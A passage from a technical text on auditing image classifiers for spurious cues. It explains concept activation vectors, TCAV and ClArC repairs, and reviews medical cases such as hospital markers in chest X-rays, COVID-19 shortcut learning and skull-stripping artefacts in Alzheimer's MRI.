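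Image edits show how the network's output changes, but not how a hidden layer represents the cue. Studying that representation, or later removing the cue from the layer, requires a direction in the layer's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) for this purpose. CAVs also suit cues without a location, such as a colour cast, because the auditor defines the concept with examples and doesn't have to mark a region.

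The auditor first collects images with the cue ($q=1$) and without it ($q=0$), for instance from inside and outside a SpRAy cluster, and records their activations $a(x)$ at the chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w^\top a(x)+b$ is positive for images with the cue and negative for the rest. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two sets and points towards the images with the cue. Scaling it to length one gives the CAV. Some cues, such as background colour and object size, have no natural "present" and "absent" states, so Delzer and Bender assign the two labels arbitrarily. Swapping the labels reverses the CAV.

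Kim and colleagues used random photographs as the examples without the concept. This is risky for a spurious cue because the cue goes along with a class. Suppose that showing a horse shifts the average activation by a vector $c$ and having a tag shifts it by $k$. If every tagged example is a horse, and a share $r$ of the untagged examples are horses, the two averages differ by

$$k+(1-r)\,c.$$

If the untagged examples are random photographs, $r$ is close to zero, so the difference contains nearly the whole horse direction and any working horse classifier will appear to rely on the tag. If the untagged examples are all horses too, $r=1$ and only $k$ remains.

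Even when all the examples come from one class, other features can still correlate with the tag. If the photographer who added it mostly worked at show-jumping events, the direction will also encode hurdles. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept. The best examples are therefore pairs, each made up of an image and a copy with the cue pasted in.

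### The TCAV score

A CAV shows where the layer represents the cue but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Kim and colleagues' method of testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures this with a directional derivative. Let $g_k$ be the part of the network that computes the logit of class $k$ from the layer's activations, and let $v$ be the CAV. The sensitivity for an image $x$ is

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{g_k(a(x)+\epsilon v)-g_k(a(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla g_k(a(x))\cdot v.$$

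$S(x)$ is positive if adding a little of the cue at this layer raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)>0$. A score near 1 suggests that the cue generally supports the class, a score near 0 suggests that it generally counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of images produce some CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, each time against a different random set, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an ImageNet network, the test correctly rejected a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra". But a cue can pass the test without being important. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, a mean of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The runs also use the same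 concept examples, so the test cannot detect badly chosen examples.

To compare the TCAV score with a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, varying how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how far each network relied on the caption. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, however often the captions were wrong, but which they relied on for cucumbers varied by network. The TCAV scores matched both patterns closely. Fifty people who answered the same question using attribution maps were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

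Like a gradient map, the derivative misses a cue whose effect on the logit has levelled off. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) avoids this by moving the activations a finite distance along the CAV and recording the new prediction. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, but the auditor has to choose the distance, and a long step can produce activations that no real image would.

### Why a separator can point away from the cue

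A linear classifier's task is to tell the two sets of examples apart, and the weights that do this best may not point in the direction in which the cue moves the activations. Take a layer with two activations,

$$a=(q+d,\;d),$$

where $q$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to the cue, such as the brightness of the scene. Adding the cue to an image raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the cue's direction is $(1,0)$.

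A classifier with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ computes

$$w_1(q+d)+w_2d=w_1q+(w_1+w_2)\,d.$$

The brightness disturbance makes the two sets overlap unless $w_2=-w_1$, which cancels it. The separator is therefore $(1,-1)$, which recovers $q$ perfectly but points 45 degrees away from the cue's direction, because its second weight only subtracts the disturbance. Noise that affects each activation separately reduces this angle. If the disturbance has variance $s^2$ and the separate noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best ratio is $w_2/w_1=-s^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$, so with equal variances the separator is $(1,-0.5)$.

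Pahde and colleagues instead estimate what the cue does to each activation, following earlier work on brain imaging. They fit $a_i\approx h_iq+b_i$ by least squares, which means choosing $h_i$ and $b_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_n\big(a_i(x_n)-h_iq_n-b_i\big)^2.$$

The best constant is $b_i=\bar a_i-h_i\bar q$, where the bars stand for averages. Substituting it and setting the derivative with respect to $h_i$ to zero gives

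$$h_i=\frac{\sum_n(a_i(x_n)-\bar a_i)(q_n-\bar q)}{\sum_n(q_n-\bar q)^2}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}.$$

The vector $h$ is the pattern-based CAV. When $q$ is either 0 or 1, $h$ equals the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. In the example, $\operatorname{cov}(q+d,q)=\operatorname{var}(q)$ and $\operatorname{cov}(d,q)=0$, so $h=(1,0)$.

The difference matters when computing sensitivities. The table uses three possible heads on the same layer, and its vectors are unscaled.

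| Logit | Change when the cue is added | Derivative along the separator | Derivative along the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1-a_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $a_1+2a_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With the separator, the cue appears to lower the class logit in both the second and third networks, so both would get a TCAV score of 0. In fact, the cue has no effect on the second network's logit and raises the third's. The pattern gives the correct derivative in every row, but the second network's TCAV score is still 0 because the score counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as not positive. It is safer to look at the sizes of the sensitivities as well.

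Separators are also sensitive to differences in scale. If one activation is rescaled to be 1,000 times larger, the cue's effect on it becomes 1,000 times larger too, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. Normalising the activations first helps, though Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step.

The pattern also has a weakness, because its derivation assumes that $d$ is unrelated to $q$. If tagged pictures are brighter by $\beta$ on average, the pattern becomes $(1+\beta,\beta)$ and contains some brightness, while the separator stays at $(1,-1)$ in this example. A pattern-based CAV therefore excludes only disturbances that are independent of the cue, so the choice of examples matters as much as before.

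### How well the two kinds of CAV align with real cues

To measure this on trained networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a cue, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and took $a(x^+)-a(x^-)$ as the cue's true direction for each pair. They compared it with each CAV by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They tested all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 networks trained on three datasets: the skin lesions with timestamps, the X-rays with raised brightness, and FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds. Pattern-based CAVs aligned significantly better than the separators, here support vector machines, in every layer on every dataset. The separators were better at distinguishing images with the cue from images without it. Normalising the activations improved their alignment, but it remained worse than that of the pattern-based CAVs.

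This result follows partly from how the pattern is calculated, because the average of many paired differences is a difference of averages, which is what the pattern estimates. A second test on FunnyBirds is more independent. Each of its ten classes has one defining part, such as a beak or a wing, and all other parts vary at random, so a network can classify the birds only by using that part. The part's TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the scores for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible, while separ
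ators gave scores closer to 0.5. On ResNet-18, every kind of CAV reached the maximum distance. But the measure counts a departure in either direction as a success, and the test included only concepts the network had to use, so it could not reveal false alarms.

The pattern is the better default for testing whether a cue changes the decision. A separator is better for sorting images by whether they contain the cue, where the angle of the vector does not matter. Repairs that act on a CAV need the cue's direction, and an error in that direction carries over to the repaired network.

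### Choosing the layer and the number of examples

Kim and colleagues measured how accurately linear classifiers recognised concepts at each layer. Colours were easy to recognise throughout the network, whereas objects and people became easier in higher layers. An auditor can therefore test for a tint in early layers, but later layers are better for a plaster. The last layers are not always best, because concepts in transformers separate most clearly at middle depths and can merge again near the output, where the network keeps mainly what its task requires, according to *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025). According to Rane and colleagues' review, *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that scores can also disagree between neighbouring layers. An auditor should compute the score at several layers and be wary of a result that appears at only one.

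Kim and colleagues found, using only 30 pictures per concept, that an ImageNet network associates dumbbells with arms. With so few examples, a linear classifier's accuracy is informative only on held-out images, because in a layer with thousands of activations it can separate almost any 60 training images perfectly, however they are labelled.

The estimated direction can be poor even when the cue is real. Suppose a cue shifts a layer of 512 activations by a total distance of 3, and each activation varies independently between images with a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ images in each set, the random error in the difference of averages has a squared length of about $512\times2/n$, so the cosine similarity with the true direction is roughly

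$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{9+1024/n}}.$$

That is 0.46 for 30 images per set and 0.85 for 300. Edited pairs need far fewer images, because subtracting an image from its edited copy cancels most of the variation between photographs.

Using more examples makes the CAV more stable but doesn't always stabilise the TCAV score. As Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*, the score counts an image as 1 if its estimated sensitivity is positive and 0 if it is negative. When the true sensitivity is zero, the estimate falls above or below zero by chance, so the image's count has a variance of 1/4 however many examples go into the CAV. They replace this count with $\Phi(S(x)/\tau(x))$, where $S(x)$ is the estimated sensitivity, $\tau(x)$ is its standard error, and $\Phi$ converts the ratio into a probability that the true sensitivity is positive. An image with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a standard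 error of 0.2 then counts as 0.69 instead of 1.

For a truly neutral image, the new vote is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, a third of the old vote's, but it doesn't shrink with more examples either. Schnoor and colleagues also advise using all the examples for one CAV instead of dividing them among many and averaging the scores. That is good advice for estimating the score, but the auditor still needs some comparison with random sets.

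### Cues that are not a single direction

A concept activation vector (CAV) relies on the cue moving the activations the same way in every image. Suppose a watermark is white on dark photographs, where it shifts an activation by +1, and black on light ones, where it shifts the activation by −1. The average shift is zero, and no single threshold separates marked from unmarked images. The auditor would then find no CAV for the cue, even though the network may use it heavily. A tag that appears in different places in different images can cause a similar problem, because each position in a convolutional layer has its own activations. Averaging each channel over all positions usually helps in that case.

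If the auditor can see the variants, the simplest solution is to use one CAV for white marks and another for black ones. Otherwise, a curved boundary can replace the flat one. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a method that learns concept activation regions with kernel support vector machines. These regions can include marked examples that lie on both sides of the unmarked ones. But a region has no single direction to remove, so it is less useful for repairing the model later.

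### Present in the layer but not used

The easiest error to make in this kind of audit is to assume that the network uses any cue that can be read from its activations. In the two-activation example, a linear classifier recovers $q$ perfectly even when the logit is $a_2$, which doesn't depend on the cue. Networks carry much information that later layers discard, so the linear classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the cue affects the decision.

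TCAV was meant to close this gap by adding the derivative. Rane and colleagues tested whether it does, using networks that classify skin lesions and an artificial black circle that imitates the view through a microscope. They trained one VGG-16 without any circles and audited it on nine versions of the test data, in which the correlation between circles and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network was the same each time, so a measure of what it uses should not have changed. But the circle's importance, as measured by a linear classifier's accuracy, rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. The TCAV scores stayed high and fluctuated, both with separator-based and with pattern-based CAVs.

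They count every score above zero as a false alarm because the network could not have learned to use circles. This goes a little too far, since an unfamiliar black border could still disturb the network's predictions. The drift is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the scores depended on which images the auditor happened to use.

ICON considers all the named concepts and the class label together. It finds the combinations of concepts that vary most closely with combinations of activations, and calculates how much of the layer's variance each explains. Where concepts overlap, the one with the largest weight gets the shared part. The early layers of the clean network represented the circle, but the later ones filtered it out, and its share was less than 1% in the last two layers on all nine versions of the data. Across ten networks trained with circles in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images,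 the circle's share at the output, among the named concepts and classes, rose from about 0% to 43%.

ICON's rule for overlaps prevents false alarms but can miss a real cue. If nearly all the melanoma images in the audit have circles and no other images do, the rule can attribute to the class label what the circle explains. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention suited to screening and recommend confirming its results with a targeted test.

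Others have tried to correct the CAVs themselves. In photographs of celebrities, neckties and beards both occur almost only on men, so their CAVs point in nearly the same direction. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts such CAVs until they are perpendicular. This keeps one concept from being mistaken for the other, but it works only for concepts the auditor has named, and the network may not represent those concepts at right angles. All these methods require the auditor to name the concept first. In their study of planted cues, Adebayo and colleagues found concept-based tests ineffective when the auditor did not know what to test for.

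Once the auditor suspects a cue, edited pairs deal with the correlation more directly. If the auditor pastes the circle onto randomly chosen images of every class, it no longer correlates with melanoma, hair or skin colour, and any difference in activations between the original and the edited copy can come only from the edit. Anders and colleagues use SpRAy to find an artefact and a CAV to verify the network's sensitivity to it. Pasted copies fit naturally between those two steps, as disambiguating data that the auditor makes for the purpose. Such edits are easy for a circle, a tag or a tint, but much harder for the size of an ovarian follicle, because enlarging the picture of a follicle also enlarges its cells.

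## What audits of medical classifiers have found

Patients with different illnesses often go to different hospitals, departments and scanners, so anything in a medical image that reveals where the image was taken can help predict the diagnosis. Several of the best-known medical audits found classifiers using such cues, and others found classifiers using objects that doctors had left in the picture.

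### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

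The pooled AUC of 0.931 is misleading because it makes the network appear to fail only at unfamiliar hospitals. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. About 74% of the image pairs that the AUC compares consist of a Mount Sinai pneumonia case and an NIH image without pneumonia. Scoring every image by its hospital's pneumonia rate orders all of these pairs correctly. The 25% of pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count half. Zech and colleagues computed an AUC of 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the X-ray.

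A second network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 regions each identified the source with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would have left most of the cue in place. The heatmaps show that the cue was available, but they don't show that the pneumonia detector used it, because they explain only the hospital network.

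Zech and colleagues got better evidence by retraining on five sets of 20,000 patients. They drew half of each set from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
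| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network performed on images from the training hospitals and the worse it performed on images from Indiana. This happened whichever hospital had more cases, so clearer images at one hospital can't explain the pattern. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

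*Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) predicted similar or worse problems in public collections of CT scans, which combine images of variable quality from many sources. It found only one earlier study that had tested its model on an independent dataset, where the model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16%.

### COVID-19 detectors

Many early COVID-19 datasets took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They trained a DenseNet-121 on it, and the network lost half of its predictive performance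 on X-rays from Spain. Performance also dropped a lot when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues using expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. They then trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, a valid sign of the disease, but they also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders.

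Editing the images confirmed that the network responds to these cues. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 in the positive image and raised them by 13.85 in the negative one. The latter change multiplies the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score as much, and four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. Each of these figures comes from a single example, so they do not establish how often the cues decide a diagnosis.

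DeGrave and colleagues also warn that the score on outside data may be too high. In the Spanish data too, shoulder position differed between positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well in both datasets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but no experiment separated those signs from the cues that both datasets share.

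Another way to test such a detector is to hide the valid evidence instead of the cue. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on clinical speech data, cites a study in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers. Testers don't need to suspect a particular cue to use this method, but they do need to know where the disease should be visible. Letting the network see only the lungs is a possible remedy. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an attempt at this by Bassi and Attux. Their LRP maps highlighted areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important, but the experiments still pointed to dataset bias.

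Later work also used more uniform data and reported lower scores. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a detector on X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76, but fell to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which covered a period almost a year longer. This drop does not show that the detector relied on a spurious cue, since the patients may also have changed.

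### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

Image preparation can also create a cue, as the padding did for aeroplanes. Before analysing a brain scan, researchers often use software to remove everything except the brain, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer and colleagues trained a small three-dimensional convolutional network on 990 scans from Alzheimer's patients and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. The scans came from ADNI, a large public research database. When the scans were skull-stripped, LRP placed most of the relevance along the edge of the brain.

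Tinauer and colleagues tested whether the network needed the tissue inside that edge by converting the scans to pure black and white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. They retrained the network on each version and also tested it on scans from Austria.

| Input | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy on Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Full scan, black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 52.5% |
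| Full scan, black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, low threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |

On ADNI, removing the contrast from the stripped scans reduced accuracy only slightly, so the shape of the brain is enough to reach nearly the same accuracy. This does not prove that the original network relied on shape alone, because each row is a different network. The heatmaps partly support that explanation, since those of the black-and-white stripped models had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with the original network's, compared with at most 0.23 for models trained on full scans.

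The Austrian results are more worrying. Skull-stripping improved accuracy by about ten percentage points on ADNI but by less than one point on the Austrian scans. Tinauer and colleagues found that stripping had shifted the brain volumes in the Austrian scans relative to ADNI, and they suggest that this shift caused the losses in accuracy. This can't fully explain them, because the black-and-white models without skull-stripping also fell to near chance, even though the volumes of those images matched well.

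### Rulers, plasters and pacemakers

Doctors photograph suspicious moles with rulers beside them or ink marks around them. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a model that rated several benign moles as more dangerous when the nearby skin was marked, which significantly lowered its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly recognised. The paper's own dataset retains images with surgical markings, which were considered less of a problem there because every lesion needed removal.

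The search for such objects is now partly automatic. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues start with a few affected images, for example from a SpRAy cluster, and fit a CAV $h$ to them. They then give every other image the score

$$s(x)=h^\top a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is its activation at the chosen layer. A person inspects the highest-scoring images that have no label for the cue and corrects the labels, and the program refits the CAV. They repeat this until the labels stop changing. Running LRP backwards from $s(x)$ instead of from a class logit then produces a map of where the cue is.

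The method was applied to photographs of skin lesions (ISIC2019), images from inside the digestive tract (HyperKvasir) and chest X-rays (CheXpert). For three of the cues, the table gives the scores' highest average precision on test images across layers and networks.

| Dataset | Cue | Class it goes with | CAV | Single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Plasters | Benign moles | 1.00 | 0.90 |
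| ISIC2019 | Rulers | Melanoma | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| CheXpert | Pacemakers | Enlarged heart | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| HyperKvasir | Insertion tubes | No disease | not measured | not measured |

The CAV's average precision depends heavily on the layer. For pacemakers in a VGG-16, it was 0.16 at an early layer and 0.87 at a later one. The scores also depend on existing labels, which are incomplete: some of the highest-scoring "clean" images turned out to contain the cue. The test seems to have used all the available training labels, so it does not show how well the loop works when it starts from a handful of images.

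No single search method found every cue. Pacemakers formed a separate SpRAy cluster but no clear PCX prototype. Insertion tubes were clearer in PCX than in SpRAy, where their cluster did not stand out from the rest. Clustering the neurons by their relevance uncovered a bluish tint that the network used in classifying melanoma.

Pahde and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy only for cues they had planted. They drew a black circle on 20% of the melanoma images, put a timestamp on 10% of the HyperKvasir images showing disease, and brightened 10% of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart. Adding the cue to every test image lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 81% to 27% on the skin lesions, from 93% to 42% on HyperKvasir and from 80% to 25% on the X-rays. With the circle added, the share of other lesions classified as melanoma rose from 4% to 85%, and damage to the images from the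 edit can't alone explain errors this one-sided.

They also added noise to heart recordings with one condition. When every test recording had the noise, false alarms for that condition rose from 0% to 43%, but accuracy fell only from 96% to 94% because the dataset covers 23 conditions.

### Cues that needed more than a heatmap

Heatmaps revealed when classifiers relied on markers, rulers and pacemakers, but worked less well for cues spread over the whole image. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards with no errors. They later learned that the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). An auditor with a record of each image's scanner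 and department could have checked for these differences before training a model.

Some cues come from human choices and leave no mark. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) mentions a public set of brain tumour scans that was biased, apparently by how radiologists chose which slices to include. Removing the valid signal may give the best evidence in such cases. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings, presumably by using differences in the recording conditions.

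### Disagreement over what is spurious

Researchers disagree about why skull-stripping raises the accuracy of MRI classifiers. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports an increase from 78.2% to 82.0% and attributes it to the removal of noise from the skull. Tinauer and colleagues saw a similar gain but attributed it to a shortcut. Their earlier paper, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, had warned that stripping creates new edges and that the software can be biased by the patient group.

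Both readings can be partly right. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline contains valid evidence, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis. The outline becomes a problem where the skull-stripping software has also shaped it. A heatmap can't separate the two effects, just as it can't show whether a classifier used a horse's flank or the lettering across it.

Signs of treatment are equally ambiguous. Doctors insert a chest tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can identify the condition from the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that such a network might do well at other hospitals, where doctors use the same treatment. But in an emergency department, it could miss patients who have not yet received a tube.

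## Removing a cue's direction from the network's activations

Once an auditor has decided that a cue is spurious and estimated its CAV, the repair that needs the least computing is to edit the activations without changing the network's weights. Anders and colleagues proposed such a repair in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, along with a variant that retrains part of the network. They call the family class artefact compensation (ClArC).

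### Projective ClArC

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts one extra step after a chosen layer:

$$h(a)=(I-vv^\top)a+vv^\top z.$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations, $v$ is the CAV scaled to length one, and $z$ is the mean activation of clean examples, those without the cue. $v^\top a$ measures how far an image's activations extend along the CAV. The step replaces it with $v^\top z$, the average value for clean examples, and leaves the part of $a$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

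The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, which computes a probability $\sigma(w^\top a+b)$ from weights $w$ and a constant $b$. With the extra step, the sum inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$w^\top h(a)+b=\underbrace{\big(w-(v^\top w)\,v\big)^\top}_{w'^\top}a+\underbrace{b+(v^\top w)(v^\top z)}_{b'}.$$

The corrected model is therefore another logistic regression, with weights $w'$ and constant $b'$. Since $v^\top w'=v^\top w-v^\top w=0$, moving the activations along $v$ no longer changes the prediction. The new constant compensates for the removed component of the weights, so a clean example with $v^\top a=v^\top z$ gets the same output as before. This can leave the boundary too close to the class that had the cue, because training placed it partly on the basis of the cue. Anders and colleagues suggest computing $z$ from all of the class's examples if the boundary should lie nearer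 the middle.

Suppose an image has activations $a=(2,1)$, where the first number is the strength of a tag and the second is the strength of a valid feature of horses. With the correct direction $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(0.2,0)$, the tag's value drops from 2 to the clean average of 0.2 and the valid feature stays at 1, so the result is $(0.2,1)$.

Now suppose the auditor has misestimated the direction as $v=(0.8,0.6)$, about 37 degrees off, and $z=0$. Then $v^\top a=2.2$, and the step subtracts $2.2\times(0.8,0.6)=(1.76,1.32)$, leaving $(0.24,-0.32)$. The tag is almost gone, but the valid feature has changed sign, so it now counts as evidence against a horse.

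Removing a wrong direction also harms predictions on images that never had the tag. Let clean horses have the activations $(0,1)$ and clean cars $(0,-1)$, and let the logit for "horse" be the sum of the two numbers. With the same wrong $v$ and $z=(0,1)$, the activations of clean horses don't change, but those of a clean car move to $(0.96,-0.28)$. The car's logit rises from $-1$ to $0.68$, so the repaired model classifies it as a horse.

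### Which examples the projection needs

The auditor estimates $v$ by comparing horse images that have the tag with horse images that don't, and $z$ is the mean activation of the images without it. This requires no tagged cars, so the auditor can use P-ClArC in a case like PASCAL VOC, where the tag never appeared without a horse. Using a single class also keeps the general look of a horse out of the CAV.

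Because these images are missing, the method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the tag moves a car's activations in the same direction as a horse's, and the second is that no other concept varies along $v$. The auditor can check the second assumption on clean images, where $v^\top a$ should hardly vary if the assumption holds. Checking the first requires an image of a tagged car, but pasting the tag onto a car image is enough.

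### Augmentative ClArC

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the same formula but computes $z$ from affected examples, so the step adds the cue instead of removing it. With $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(2,1)$, a clean car at $(0,-1)$ moves to $(2,-1)$, where a tagged car would be. The auditor then applies this step to a random share of examples from every class while continuing to train the layers after it. The tag now appears on cars as often as on horses, so relying on it raises the loss. The earlier layers stay frozen, since changing them could change the cue's direction. If the cue is a watermark or another simple mark, the auditor can paste it into the training images instead.

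A-ClArC in effect creates data that separates the cue from the class, either in the images or in the network's activations. Unlike P-ClArC, it lets the later layers learn to use other features in place of the cue, but it needs training data and much more computation.

### Retraining experiments on digits and ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first tried A-ClArC on the handwritten digits, where some images of one class were coloured. Some networks scored only 10% when every digit had the colour. After further training with colour added to all classes, every network did about as well when all the digits were coloured as on a test set coloured like the original training data.

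The results on ImageNet were more mixed. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16 for ten epochs on 100 classes. For the A-ClArC copy, they pasted a suspected artefact into some of the training images, and for the ordinary copy they pasted nothing. They then tested both copies with the artefact pasted into every validation image. With a pattern of jigsaw pieces, the ordinary copy's accuracy fell sharply, while the A-ClArC copy's returned to about 50%. A-ClArC also improved accuracy clearly for the Chinese watermark on cartons and slightly for mannequin heads. It made little or no difference for the garbage-truck watermark, another, small watermark in the corner of carton images, and the rounded corners of some stole pictures, mostly because pasting these artefacts had barely harmed either copy. Accuracy on unaltered images did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

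They also ran A-ClArC with CAVs, at the input and after the fourth and tenth layers of the network's convolutional part. At the best layer for each of four cues, the retrained network was nearly as accurate with the cue added as without it. But they used the same CAV to retrain the network and to add the cue in the test, so the result shows only that the network learned to ignore that direction. LRP maps of real images suggested that the repair worked for three of the cues. For the fourth, a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, the maps still showed relevance on part of the pattern, so the CAV had probably not captured it fully.

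### Projection on ImageNet, skin lesions and faces

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC similarly. They added the CAV to the activations of every test image, which should make the network favour the class associated with the cue, and then applied the projection. The table gives the average score of that class. The ImageNet scores are logits divided by the largest logit for the image, and the others are probabilities.

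| Dataset | Cue and class | Layer | Original | CAV added | CAV added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mannequin head, "stole" | 4 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ISIC 2019 | Coloured plaster, benign mole | 10 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Adience | Shirt collar, "male" | 10 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

On the skin lesions, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11 when the CAV was added and returned to 0.96 after the projection. These figures look better than they are. For any number $c$,

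$$h(a+cv)=h(a),$$

so the projection removes any added multiple of $v$, whatever $v$ stands for. A CAV that encoded the wrong feature would pass this part of the test just as easily. The more informative figures are those for adding the CAV, which confirm that the direction favours the class in question. Anders and colleagues recognise the problem and use LRP maps to check what each CAV encodes. On three photographs of moles with plasters, projecting at layer 10 reduced the relevance of the plasters and increased that of the moles. They did not test whether the network would now recognise a melanoma with a plaster beside it, which is the error that could harm a patient.

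The coloured digits were a fairer test because the researchers added the colour themselves. P-ClArC improved accuracy on these digits, whereas projecting out a random direction lowered it considerably. The benefit varied a lot between colours and classes, possibly because each CAV came from a single class.

This weakness was most obvious on Adience, a collection of face photographs. A VGG-16 predicted gender on it with 94.02% accuracy. Shirt collars are common in its pictures of men and rare in those of women, so Anders and colleagues estimated the CAV from pictures of men with and without collars. On pictures of men, the projection suppressed the collar, but also visible ears, which often appear with it. On pictures of women, it did not reliably suppress the collar, and the CAV responded to long hair and a pearl necklace as if they were collars.

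The projection at layer 10 corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also spoiled 0.4% of the correct predictions for men and 0.9% of those for women. Overall accuracy fell because correct predictions were far more numerous than errors. If the network was 94% accurate for both groups, the projection fixed about 2 errors and caused 8 or 9 new ones for every 1,000 women. Collars do predict gender in the original test set, so even a successful repair can lower accuracy there. In this case, though, the maps suggest that an inaccurate direction caused some of the damage.

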